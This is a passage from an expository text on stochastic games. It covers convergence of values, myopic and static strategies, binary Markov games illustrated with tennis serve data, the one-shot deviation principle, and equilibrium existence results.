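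The running time is polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies, but that number grows exponentially with the number of states. With two choices per state, each player has 1,024 such strategies in a game with 10 states and more than a million in one with 20. The running time of an earlier algorithm by Hansen, Koucký and others was also polynomial in the number of choices when the number of states was fixed, but it grew doubly exponentially with the number of states.

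Solving the discounted game for a small λ can give a misleading answer. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games*, prove that the error is at most a constant times λ^(1/a), where a is no larger than the product, over all states, of the number of choices available to the player with fewer options in that state. In Renault's game a is 2, which matches the error of about √λ. With ten states and two choices in each, a could be as large as 1,024. Even if λ were 10^−100, λ^(1/a) would be about 0.8, so the bound would guarantee very little.

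*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) improves the known bounds on how hard it is to calculate long-run average values. It is still unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, even for games in which players take turns and one tries to reach a goal.

### When there is no limit

The convergence proof requires that players have finitely many choices. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) constructs a game with only four states in which each player chooses a number from an interval. Payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with these numbers, but neither the discounted values nor the averages over n rounds converge. The transition probabilities oscillate infinitely often as the players' numbers approach 0, which makes the values oscillate too.

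Renault gives a simpler example, based on work by Bruno Ziliotto. State A pays 0 per round and state B pays 1. In state A, player 1 chooses a number α from the list 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Play moves to B with probability α, but with probability α² the payoff becomes 0 for ever. In state B, player 2 chooses any β from 0 to 1/2. Play moves to A with probability β, but with probability β² the payoff becomes 1 for ever. Each player wants to leave the state they choose in, but a higher chance of leaving also means a higher risk of being stuck with its payoff.

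When λ is small, player 1 wants to choose an α close to √λ. If √λ is on the list, the value is close to 1/2. If √λ is 1/8, 1/32, 1/128 and so on, the nearest numbers on the list are half or twice as large as √λ, and the values approach a number no greater than 4/9. Someone who solved the game only for λ = 1/16, 1/256 and 1/4096 would see the values settle near 1/2 and wrongly conclude that they converge as λ shrinks.

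The transition probabilities in this example are simple polynomials, so the problem comes from the gaps in player 1's list. Jérôme Bolte, Stéphane Gaubert and Vigeral proved that the discounted values converge in a large class of games with infinitely many choices. This class includes games in which players choose from intervals and all payoffs and transition probabilities are polynomials in their choices.

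## Testing whether the same play is right at every stake

When all payoffs grow in proportion to the stake, V(s) = s V(1) and one table works for every stake. One table can also be enough when payoffs do not scale this way, and a simple comparison of tables can identify many of these games.

### Comparing two tables

A positive affine transformation multiplies all of a player's payoffs in a table by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each. If one choice earned him 2 more than another and we multiply by 3, it now earns him 6 more, so his best replies do not change. If we transform every player's payoffs this way, the equilibria do not change either, even if we use different numbers for different players. In a zero-sum game, the value changes in the same way as the payoffs, as it did in Pick-a-Hand when we tripled the stake or added 2 to every cell.

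The test should compare the payoff tables of the one-shot games, not those of the stage games. In the two-round version of Pick-a-Hand, the second round's stage payoffs are three times the first round's, yet Chooser's best probability of picking left changes from 2/5 to 2/3.

The added amount can also depend on the other players' choices, since a player cannot affect those by changing his own. This is why the column player in Raghavan's two-state game could keep mixing half and half.

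The same play can be right in two tables that fail this test, for instance if one choice is best in both whatever the other players do.

### When the state only adds to payoffs

Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave conditions under which a single table is enough. The first is that each player's payoff is a sum c(s) + d(a), where c(s) depends only on the state s and d(a) only on the players' choices a. The second is that the chances of the next state depend on the players' choices but not on the current state. Parthasarathy, Tijs and Vrieze (1984), in *Stochastic games with state independent transitions and separable rewards*, studied games with both properties.

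With discount factor β, a player's total is

c(s₁) + d(a₁) + β[c(s₂) + d(a₂)] + β²[c(s₃) + d(a₃)] + …

The choices in round 1 determine the chances of s₂, so we can count βc(s₂) as part of round 1. Doing the same in every later round gives

c(s₁) + [d(a₁) + βc(s₂)] + β[d(a₂) + βc(s₃)] + …

Nobody can influence c(s₁). On average, every bracket is an entry from the same table,

d(a) + β Σ q(s′ | a) c(s′),

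where q(s′ | a) is the chance that the next state is s′. The players therefore face this table in every round, whatever the state. It contains the current payoff plus the expected effect on the next round. Later rounds add the same amount to every cell.

For example, suppose the row player wins 1 coin after Top and Left or after Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise. There is also a high state, in which she receives 4 extra coins per round, and a low state, in which she receives none. The next state is high after Top and Left, and low otherwise. If β is 1/2, the fixed table is as follows.

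| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + 1/2 × 4 = 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Its value is 3/4, and the row player should pick Top with probability 1/4 in both states. The whole game is worth 3/4 + 3/8 + 3/16 + … = 1.5 if it starts in the low state and 5.5 if it starts in the high state. Shapley's method gives the same answer. With continuation values of 1.5 and 5.5, the one-shot game adds 0.75 to every cell of this table in the low state and 4.75 in the high state.

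In both states, the row player's optimal strategy for the stage game alone is to mix half and half. If she did this in the full game, the column player could always pick Right, and starting from the low state she would earn a total of 1 instead of 1.5.

The same rearrangement works for long-run averages, with β replaced by 1. The diagonal then contains 5 and 1, so the row player picks Top with probability 1/6 and secures 5/6 per round. Unlike in the Big Match, she does not need to count her opponent's past moves.

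If the condition on transitions fails, the right play can differ between stakes. For example, suppose that playing Top and Left keeps the players in the high state but cannot return them to it from the low state. With β = 1/2, the row player should then pick Top with probability 0.24 in the high state and 1/2 in the low state.

### Choices that are not always available

Sobel calls a solution myopic if one can deduce it from a static problem. The name is a little misleading, because the static problem includes the value of reaching a good state in the next round.

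His third condition is that players can repeat the static solution forever, which matters when the state limits their choices. Suppose the static solution for a shop is to start each week with 10 items, and the shop cannot return unsold goods. It can keep restocking to 10, because sales only reduce its stock. But if it begins with 15, it cannot start the first week with 10.

In 1985, Köchel showed by example that Sobel's assumptions were slightly too weak. His correction, *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”*, gives alternative assumptions that make myopic play optimal from every starting state. Myopic play can be optimal from one starting state but not from another. Suppose a player earns 10 per round for choosing position A, 4 for B and 5 for C. From C she can choose only B or C, and from B she can choose any position. The static solution is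 A, which she can repeat for ever once she reaches it. But if she starts in C and always picks the available position that pays more that round, she stays in C and earns 5 per round for ever. With any discount factor above 1/6, she should accept 4 for one round to reach A.

### Affine and homogeneous models

Sobel's second condition excludes states that build up or wear away gradually, such as a firm's reputation. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) gives new conditions for affine models, in which the next state can depend on the current one, but only through multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. The paper applies these conditions to fish farming and to competing firms that advertise.

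Suppose two firms each have a stock of goodwill, and three quarters of it survives from one round to the next. A campaign costs 1.5 coins and adds one unit from the next round on. Each unit earns its owner 1 coin per round and costs the rival 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.8, a new unit is worth

0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6² + … = 2

coins to its owner, where 0.6 is the discount factor times the share that survives. It costs the rival 1.2 coins. These amounts do not depend on how much goodwill either firm already has, so the firms face the same table in every round.

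| | Firm 2 advertises | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 advertises | −0.7, −0.7 | 0.5, −1.2 |
| Firm 1 does not | −1.2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does better by advertising, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither advertised. Both firms advertising in every round is therefore an equilibrium of the whole game. It may not be the only one, because the firms could also base their choices on what happened in earlier rounds.

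In 2010, Sobel and Wei extended the approach to homogeneous payoffs in *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*. A payoff is homogeneous if multiplying the state by some factor multiplies the payoff by a power of that factor. The best decision may then be to use a fixed proportion of the state rather than a fixed amount. Suppose a person's utility in each round is the square root of what she spends, her discount factor is 0.6, and her savings earn no interest. She should spend 64% of her remaining money in every round, whether she has 100 coins or 100,000.

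Later work covers games that can be simplified even if they do not reduce to one table. Ning (2021), in *Reducible Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, describes games with several state variables, such as the capacities of competing firms, that can be solved using a smaller game without those variables. The players' equilibrium values then have explicit formulas.

### Rounds that can only be won or lost

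In tennis, the state is the score. A point has only two outcomes, and its importance varies greatly with the score. Yet under certain assumptions, players should mix their shots the same way at every score.

Walker, Wooders and Amir (2011), in *Equilibrium play in matches*, call such contests binary Markov games. In each state the players play a point game, whose table gives the row player's chance π of winning the point. If she wins it, play moves to a state worth v(win) to her, and if she loses it, to a state worth v(lose). Her entry in the one-shot game is

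π v(win) + (1 − π) v(lose) = v(lose) + π [v(win) − v(lose)].

The difference v(win) − v(lose) is the importance of the point. The one-shot game multiplies every π in the table by this difference and adds v(lose) to every cell. So if winning the point is better than losing it, the one-shot game is a positive affine transformation of the point game, and the players can ignore the score.

A tennis serve provides a numerical example. The server aims left or right while the receiver prepares for one side. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) gives an illustrative point game in which the receiver should prepare for left with probability 2/3, and the server then wins 65% of points. The second column below lists the server's chances of winning the point that produce those results. The other two columns give her chance of winning the current tennis game, which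 requires at least four points and a lead of two. At 30–40, the server loses the game if she loses the next point. At 40–0, she needs one more point and has several chances to win it.

| Server aims, receiver prepares | Chance of winning the point | Chance of winning the game from 30–40 | Chance of winning the game from 40–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.58 | 0.450 | 0.988 |
| Left, right | 0.79 | 0.612 | 0.994 |
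| Right, left | 0.73 | 0.566 | 0.993 |
| Right, right | 0.49 | 0.380 | 0.986 |

The point at 30–40 is about 28 times as important as the one at 40–0. Winning the point rather than losing it raises the server's chance of taking the game by 0.775 at 30–40, but by only 0.028 at 40–0. Even so, she should aim left with probability 8/15 at both scores.

Walker and colleagues prove that if winning a point always helps, playing an equilibrium of each point game is an equilibrium of the match. If every point game has only one equilibrium, this is the match's only equilibrium. A player who plays each point optimally also secures as much as possible in the match. A tennis game could in theory go on forever, but in this example the server's chance of winning a point is always between 0.49 and 0.79, so play is sure to end. This avoids the problem with locally optimal strategies in Everett's games.

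One still has to know which outcome counts as winning the point, and this can depend on the rest of the match. *The value of a draw in quasi-binary matches* (Lasso de la Vega and Volij, 2016) gives a three-state example in which endless play counts as a draw.

- In state 1, only player 2 has a choice. Player 1 wins the match at once with probability 1/2 or δ, whichever he picks, and otherwise play moves to state 2.
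- In state 2, player 1 can return to state 1 or move to state 3.
- In state 3, she wins the match with probability p and otherwise loses it.

When p is 0.6, raising δ from 0 to 0.01 changes state 1 only slightly but reverses player 1's best choice in state 2. If δ is 0, player 2 can send play back to state 2 forever, so player 1 should move to state 3. If δ is 0.01, player 1 should always return to state 1, because she is then sure to win eventually.

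### When a draw is possible

With a third outcome, one number can no longer describe what is at stake. If a draw is worth v(draw), the one-shot entry becomes

v(lose) + [v(win) − v(lose)] × [chance of a win + e × chance of a draw],

where e = [v(draw) − v(lose)] / [v(win) − v(lose)]. The importance of the round still drops out, but e remains, and it can change with the score.

Lasso de la Vega and Volij use a simplified chess game as an example. When player 1 plays White, her chances of a win, a draw and a loss are as follows.

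| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 8/27, 1/3, 10/27 |
| Bottom | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

Suppose this is the last game of a match. If player 1 is behind and needs a win, a draw is worth nothing to her, so e = 0. If she is ahead and needs only a draw, e = 1. If the match is level and a draw would split the prize, e = 1/2.

| What player 1 needs | Worth of a draw (e) | Value of the game | Probability of Top |
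|---|---|---|---|
| A win | 0 | 0.429 | 0.643 |
| Match level | 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.612 |
| At least a draw | 1 | 0.787 | 0.574 |

Her best mixture varies only slightly with the score. If she picks Top with probability 0.6 in all three cases, she gives up about 0.03 when she needs a win and 0.01 when she needs only a draw.

The answer is simpler if the players replay the same game after a draw. They are then back where they started, so e must equal the value of the point game. In the example, e = 2/3 gives a table whose value is also 2/3, and player 1 picks Top with probability 3/5. This calculation uses only the chances in the chess game, so the answer is the same at every score.

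Lasso de la Vega and Volij prove that this method gives an equilibrium whenever each state leads to only two other states and a draw is never certain. They also show that both restrictions are necessary. In Everett's opening example, one pair of choices always repeats the round, and the row player has no strategy that guarantees the full value. The same problem arises with two copies of the round when that pair of choices moves play from each copy to the other, because each state then has three possible successors.

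### Do tennis players ignore the score?

If the theory describes tennis, a server should win equally often with every direction she uses, because otherwise she could gain by using the better one more often. Her choice of direction should also not depend on the score or on her earlier serves.

Mark Walker and John Wooders tested these predictions in 2001 with about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. They could not reject equal win rates, though they found that players switched direction too often. The sample was small for the purpose. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) points out that the win rates differed by at least 5% in 29 of Walker and Wooders's 40 comparisons, but only two of these differences were statistically significant.

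Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, with 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches played between 2005 and 2009. When men hit first serves from the right-hand side of the court, they won 65.0% of points after serving to the left and 64.7% after serving to the right. The statistical test has a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. For men's first serves, it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level only once. For women's first serves, it did so in 45% of the runs, mostly because of matches in which the receiver was ranked lower. Both men's and women's serve directions still depended partly on their previous serves.

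These results support equal win rates on average, but they do not test whether players serve the same way at every score, because they pool points of high and low importance. *Minimax Under Pressure* separates these points for ten of the best male servers from 2010 to 2015, and distinguishes serves to the middle of the court, to the side and at the receiver's body. Across the ten players, it rejects with 99% confidence the combined prediction that win rates are equal and serving patterns do not change. Most of the evidence against equal win rates disappears when the paper pools all points.

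Under pressure, eight of the ten players tended to use their more successful serves more often. John Isner's strongest serve from the left-hand side was the wide one, but he used it for only 38% of his serves from that side on ordinary points and preferred it on important ones. This may be a mistake that receivers could exploit, or it may be sensible to save the best serve if receivers get used to one they see often. In that case, the state would have to include earlier serves, and each choice would affect later points as well as the current one.

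In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) include the directions of the previous two first serves in the state. Treating each point as a one-shot game then requires both that winning a point always helps and that the best serve for the current point doesn't hurt the server's chances later. They reject equal win rates across serve directions for most of the elite players they studied. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better directions, if Djokovic had not adapted. Small improvements on each point add up over a game, so raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

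Yet the players' mistakes seem to come mostly from using a table with the wrong chances of success in each direction, rather than from using the same table at every score. The model that usually fits best is one in which the server tries only to win the current point but misjudges those chances. Given the server's beliefs, planning the whole service game would add almost nothing.

Importance also matters if extra effort tires the player. Suppose that trying harder raises her chance of winning a point by 5 percentage points, but the fatigue is as bad for her as losing 0.01 of a game. In the earlier example, the extra effort is worth 0.039 of a game at 30–40 and only 0.0014 at 40–0, so she should make it only at 30–40. The affine test fails because the fatigue does not grow with the importance of the point. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) studies how professionals divide limited effort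 between points of unequal value, and concludes that elite players do so efficiently.

### How much a player loses by never adjusting

Even when the test fails, a player may prefer one fixed mixture because it is easier to remember and carry out. Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024) call this a static strategy in *The Price of History-Independent Strategies in Games with Inter-Temporal Externalities* and calculate how much of the long-run average payoff it can secure.

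In general, a player who uses the same mixture in every state may secure nothing. In one of their examples, a single player starts in state 1, where going left pays 0 and keeps her there, and going right pays 1 and takes her to state 2. In state 2, either direction pays 1, but left takes her back to state 1 and right traps her in a state that pays 0 for ever. She can earn 1 in every round by alternating right and left. If she uses the same mixture in both states, she either always goes left and earns nothing, or eventually falls into the trap.

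A static strategy does better if no payoff is negative and the next state depends only on the player's latest choice. Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that it can then secure at least a quarter of the game's value v. In some state, a suitable mixture secures at least v in the current round. In every round, the player uses that mixture with probability 1/2 and otherwise makes the choice that leads to that state. She is therefore in that state and using that mixture in a quarter of all rounds.

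No higher fraction is possible in general. Suppose the numbers 0 to 4 form a circle, and a player earns 1 whenever she picks the number that follows her previous one. She can earn 1 in every round by going around the circle. The best static strategy picks two neighbouring numbers with equal probability, and earns an average of 1/4 per round.

The guarantee rises to a half in games that repeat one zero-sum table and add a bonus that depends on the player's previous and current choices. The bonus must never be negative, and it must be the same in both directions between any two choices. If the bonus is one amount for the previous choice plus another for the current one, the value of a choice doesn't depend on the choice before it, so the game meets Sobel's conditions and a static strategy loses nothing.

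These guarantees do not cover costs for switching, which can make payoffs negative. If the repeated table has only two choices per player, a static strategy is optimal whatever the cost. With more choices, the loss depends on the details. In one example with three choices each, the row player loses 1, 2 or 3 coins if her opponent matches her first, second or third choice, and pays c coins for every switch. A static strategy is optimal if c is below 0.71 or above 0.78. Between these values, the optimal strategy depends on her previous choice, but it saves her at most 1/174 of a coin per round. (Tsodikovich and colleagues give 37/2088, which does not agree with their formula for the value.)

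In another of their examples, the row player has four choices arranged in a circle. The first and third earn 1 against Left, and the second and fourth earn 1 against Right. She can repeat her last choice or move to the one before it for free, but any other switch costs c. If she picks between the two free options with equal probability, she guarantees herself 1/2 whatever c is. Any static strategy that mixes choices sometimes requires a switch that costs c, so if c is high enough, the best static strategy is to always repeat one choice, which guarantees only 0.

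## Finding equilibria when interests partly agree

When the players' interests are not strictly opposed, a one-shot game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the continuation values depend on which equilibrium the players will use later.

The two friends who each choose A or B are Ana, who prefers A, and Ben, who prefers B. Suppose the game ends once they agree. If they disagree, they get nothing in that round and choose again in the next, with a discount factor of 1/2. If playing again is worth v to Ana and w to Ben, the one-shot game is as follows, with Ana's payoff first.

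| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses A | 3, 1 | v/2, w/2 |
| Ana chooses B | v/2, w/2 | 1, 3 |

If the friends expect to settle on A in the next round, v is 3 and w is 1, so disagreeing now is worth 1.5 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. Both choosing A is then an equilibrium of the table, and it gives Ana 3 and Ben 1, as they expected. Both choosing B is not an equilibrium, because Ana would rather wait for 1.5 than accept 1. The friends can settle on B only if they also expect B later.

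The game has exactly three stationary equilibria. In the first, both friends always choose A, and in the second, both always choose B. In the third, each picks their own favourite with probability 0.82, and the game is worth 0.90 to each of them. In the single round, the probability and the payoff were both 0.75. Disagreement does less harm when the friends have a second chance, so each picks their favourite more often.

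### The one-shot deviation principle

In 1964, A. M. Fink and M. Takahashi separately extended Shapley's theorem to games with any finite number of players and any payoffs. With discounting and finitely many states and choices, these games always have an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Any given stationary strategies determine what each player would earn from each state, and using those amounts as continuation values gives a one-shot game for each state. By the one-shot deviation principle, the strategies are an equilibrium from every starting state exactly when their play in each state is a Nash equilibrium of that state's one-shot game.

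One half of the proof is short. If a player could gain d by switching choices in some state's one-shot game, she could start from that state, switch once, and then return to her usual strategy. This would raise her payoff in the whole game by d, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium.

Sorin proves the other half in a few lines in *Discounted Stochastic Games*. Suppose no player can gain by switching in any one-shot game, and let one player depart from her strategy as often as she likes while the others keep to theirs. Define her balance as the discounted payoffs she has received so far plus the discounted continuation value of the current state. Her balance starts at what her usual strategy would earn. It cannot rise on average in any round, because that would require a gain in a one-shot game. After many rounds, the discounted continuation value is close to zero, so the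 balance nearly equals her actual payoff. She therefore cannot gain, even by accepting losses now for the sake of later rounds.

The same argument bounds the error of an approximate solution. If no player can gain more than ε by deviating in any one-shot game, the balance rises by at most ε in the first round, βε in the second and so on. Levy (2013) notes in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* that no player can then gain more than ε/(1 − β) in the whole game. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the one-shot games can grow to as much as 0.1 in the whole game.

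If a growing stake multiplies every player's payoffs, the growth factor m replaces β under the same condition as in the zero-sum contraction proof. Ana and Ben would face the same table if their discount factor were 1/4 and the stake doubled after every disagreement.

### Why repeated calculation may not settle

Shapley's proof relied on the fact that a small change in a zero-sum table changes its value only slightly. When interests partly agree, a small change can make equilibrium payoffs jump. Suppose disagreement is worth 0.5 to Ben. If it is worth 0.95 to Ana, both choosing B is an equilibrium that gives her 1. If it is worth 1.05 to her, the only equilibrium is both choosing A, which gives her 3.

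The existence proof therefore uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani. Starting from any stationary strategies, one can calculate the continuation values, build the one-shot games, and list every player's best replies in each state. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that appears in its own list. Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the list is never empty, the list contains every mixture of its members, and a limit of best replies is always a best reply to the limit of the strategies. Best replies in these games meet all three conditions, but the theorem does not give a way to find the equilibrium.

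*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Martin Zinkevich and others that value iteration cannot in general find stationary equilibria when interests are mixed. In the following game, which is of the kind they studied, only player 1 decides in state 1 and only player 2 decides in state 2. The discount factor is 3/4.

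| Current state and choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, to collect the 3 in state 1 again. If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep as well. So no stationary equilibrium is pure. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

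Value iteration starting from 0 never finds these probabilities. From the second iteration on, the calculated choices repeat the same cycle of five forever.

| Repetition | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 7, 12, … | sends | keeps |
| 3, 8, 13, … | sends | sends |
| 4, 9, 14, … | keeps | sends |
| 5, 10, 15, … | keeps | keeps |
| 6, 11, 16, … | keeps | keeps |

Knowing the exact continuation values would not help either. With those values, each player does equally well by keeping or sending, so any mixture is a best reply. Player 1's probability of 2/3 is right only because it makes player 2 indifferent, and it cannot be worked out from player 1's own payoffs.

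The cycle still gives an equilibrium if the players keep repeating its five pairs of choices in reverse order, because neither can then gain by deviating. This equilibrium depends on the round number as well as the state.

### What stationary equilibria leave out

In some equilibria, the players' choices depend on what they did earlier. Suppose two players face this prisoner's dilemma in every round, with a discount factor of 2/3.

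| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has one state, so stationary strategies give the same continuation value after every outcome. Adding the same amount to every cell leaves defection 1 coin better than cooperation, whatever the other player does. Always defecting is therefore the only stationary equilibrium, however patient the players are. This also holds if the stake grows by the same factor after every outcome.

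Now suppose both players plan to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect for ever after that. Mutual cooperation for ever is worth 2 + 4/3 + 8/9 + … = 6 to each player, and mutual defection for ever is worth 3. Before any defection, the one-shot game therefore adds 2/3 × 6 = 4 to each player's payoff in the cell where both cooperate, and 2/3 × 3 = 2 in the other cells.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
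|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who defects gets 5 instead of 6. The one-shot method still works, but only after we add a record of past defections to the state. That record matters only because the players base their choices on it, not because the rules of the game require it.

Stationary equilibria still have advantages. He and Sun (2017) write in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* that in such an equilibrium "bygones" really are "bygones". Players who face the same prospects behave the same way, however they got there. Deng and colleagues add that stationary equilibria involve no threats that a player would not want to carry out. But the threat in the example is credible too, since defecting for ever is itself an equilibrium. Searching only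 among stationary strategies is simpler, but here it also rules out the outcome that both players prefer.

### Working with sets of continuation values

In 1990, Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to find equilibria of this kind without listing histories. Their method replaces the single continuation value for each player with a set W of possible pairs of continuation values. For each outcome of the current round, one chooses a pair from W as the payoffs promised to the players from the next round on. These promises turn the current round into a one-shot game, and W is said to generate the payoffs of any Nash equilibrium of that game. B(W) is the set of all payoffs that W generates.

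If W generates every pair it contains, all of those pairs are equilibrium payoffs of the whole game, because the players can keep each promise by making further promises from W. In the prisoner's dilemma, the set {(6, 6), (3, 3)} has this property. To generate (6, 6), both players cooperate and are promised (6, 6) if they do and (3, 3) if anyone defects. To generate (3, 3), both defect and are promised (3, 3) whatever happens.

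We can also add (5.4, 3.6) and (3.6, 5.4), which come from the players taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. For the first pair, player 1 defects, player 2 cooperates, and the promise is (3.6, 5.4). Player 1 gets 3 + 2/3 × 3.6 = 5.4, and player 2 gets 0 + 2/3 × 5.4 = 3.6. If player 2 defected instead, the promise would become (3, 3) and she would get only 1 + 2/3 × 3 = 3.

The set of all equilibrium payoffs is the largest set that generates itself. One can find it by starting with a set W large enough to contain every possible payoff and repeatedly replacing W with B(W). A larger set of promises never generates fewer payoffs, so the sets can only shrink, and they converge to the set of equilibrium payoffs. In the example, one can start with all pairs of totals from 0 to 9. A player can always defect and get at least 1 plus 2/3 of the lowest promise. The lowest total in the set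 therefore rises from 0 to 1, 1.67, 2.11 and so on towards 3, so no equilibrium can give a player less than 3.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti allowed for players who see only a public signal of each other's choices, such as a market price. The payoffs promised for later rounds then depend on the signal. A game with several states needs one set of equilibrium payoff pairs per state, and each promise must come from the next state's set. If every payoff is proportional to the stake, the set at stake 8 is the set at stake 1 with every payoff multiplied by 8.

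*Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) proves that in two-player games with finitely many states and choices, the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges as players become more patient (as the discount factor approaches 1), but the set of all equilibrium payoffs need not converge.

### When there are too many states

Fink and Takahashi's theorem requires finitely many states, and later work extends it to infinitely many states, provided they can be listed in a sequence. But if a state variable such as a firm's capital can take any value in an interval, the states can't be listed this way, and stationary equilibria may not exist.

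Levy's first example has one active player in each round, two choices and no chance moves. The state includes an endless sequence of 1s and −1s, and each round removes the first term. The active player wants to match the next player's choice if the first term is 1 and to do the opposite if it is −1. Each player's best choice therefore depends on the next player's, and there is no last round from which to work back. Levy proves that stationary strategies cannot form even an approximate equilibrium if they are regular enough for average payoffs to be defined. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, the transitions or the discount factor. Equilibria do exist if players can base their choices on the history of play.

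Levy also gave an example in which random noise spreads out the next state, as many economic models assume. It relied on a one-shot game whose equilibria were all supposed to be far from every equilibrium of a slightly altered version. McLennan found that the game lacked this property and that no game could have it. *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games With No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"* (Levy and McLennan, 2015) gives a working replacement, in which some payoffs vary with the state as irregularly as the path of a randomly jostled particle. The replacement is less of a problem in practice than the first example, because games with this kind of noise always have approximate stationary equilibria.

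He and Sun explain where the usual proof fails. With this many states, one looks for a fixed point among continuation values instead of strategies, and the standard theorem requires every average of equilibrium payoffs in a one-shot game to be an equilibrium payoff too. This condition often fails. In a single round of Ana and Ben's game, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are equilibrium payoffs, but their average, (2, 2), is not. The friends could get (2, 2) on average by letting a coin toss they both see decide between A and B.

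He and Sun prove that random shocks in the state can replace the outside coin and still guarantee a stationary equilibrium. Their condition is that the previous round affects the distribution of the shock only through coarser information than the full state. For example, demand in a market may depend on whether a firm entered last year, but not on the exact price it charged.

### Games without discounting

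Everett's recursive games and games with long-run average payoffs do not discount later rounds, so the balance argument fails for them. Vieille nevertheless proved in 2000 that two-player games with finitely many states and choices have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, summarise the proof in two steps. Vieille first solved games that pay nothing until they end, in which player 2's final payoffs are positive and player 2 can force the game to end. He then showed that a solution for these games gives one for all two-player games. The strategies are almost stationary, but each player also tracks how often the opponent makes each choice and punishes the opponent if the frequencies are wrong.

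Simpler strategies are enough in two-player recursive games with one continuing state. In 1996, János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze proved that every such game has a stationary ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. The result does not extend to games with several continuing states or three players. In 1997, they published a three-player counterexample in which each player can quit or wait in each round. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and it pays nothing if nobody ever does.

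| Who quits | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player quits with some fixed positive probability. Player 1 gets 3 if player 3 quits alone and 0 if player 2 does, and he is willing to quit only if player 2 quits more often than player 3. By the same reasoning, player 2 is willing to quit only if player 3 quits more often than player 1, and player 3 only if player 1 quits more often than player 2. These three conditions cannot all hold. If one or more of the players never quit, someone can also gain by changing strategy.

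The players can reach an equilibrium by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, while the others wait, and the cycle repeats. The game is then worth 1 to the player whose turn it is, 2 to the next player and 1 to the third. The player whose turn it is gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from waiting. If the next player quit early, she would average 1/2 instead of 2. The third player expects 1 whether she quits early or waits. So no player can gain by deviating, but the continuation values have to change from round to round.

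Solan used such cycles in 1999 to prove that every three-player game with one continuing state has an ε-equilibrium. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, extend the idea to three-player stopping games, where the payoffs for quitting can vary over time and at random. For more than three players, their proof requires the players' observations to always contain enough new randomness to replace public coin tosses. They do not know whether four-player games need this condition.

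Solan and Vieille solved another class of games in December 2025. These games have any number of players, one continuing state, no payoff until the end and only positive final payoffs. Some combinations of the players' choices guarantee that play continues. Two of these combinations are linked if they differ in only one player's choice, and chains of links join them into groups. An equilibrium exists if no group is rectangular. A rectangular group consists of every combination of some set of choices for each player. For instance, suppose play is sure to continue after Top-Left, Top-Right and Bottom-Left, but can end after Bottom-Right. The first three combinations form a single group, which is not rectangular because Bottom-Right is missing, so an equilibrium exists.

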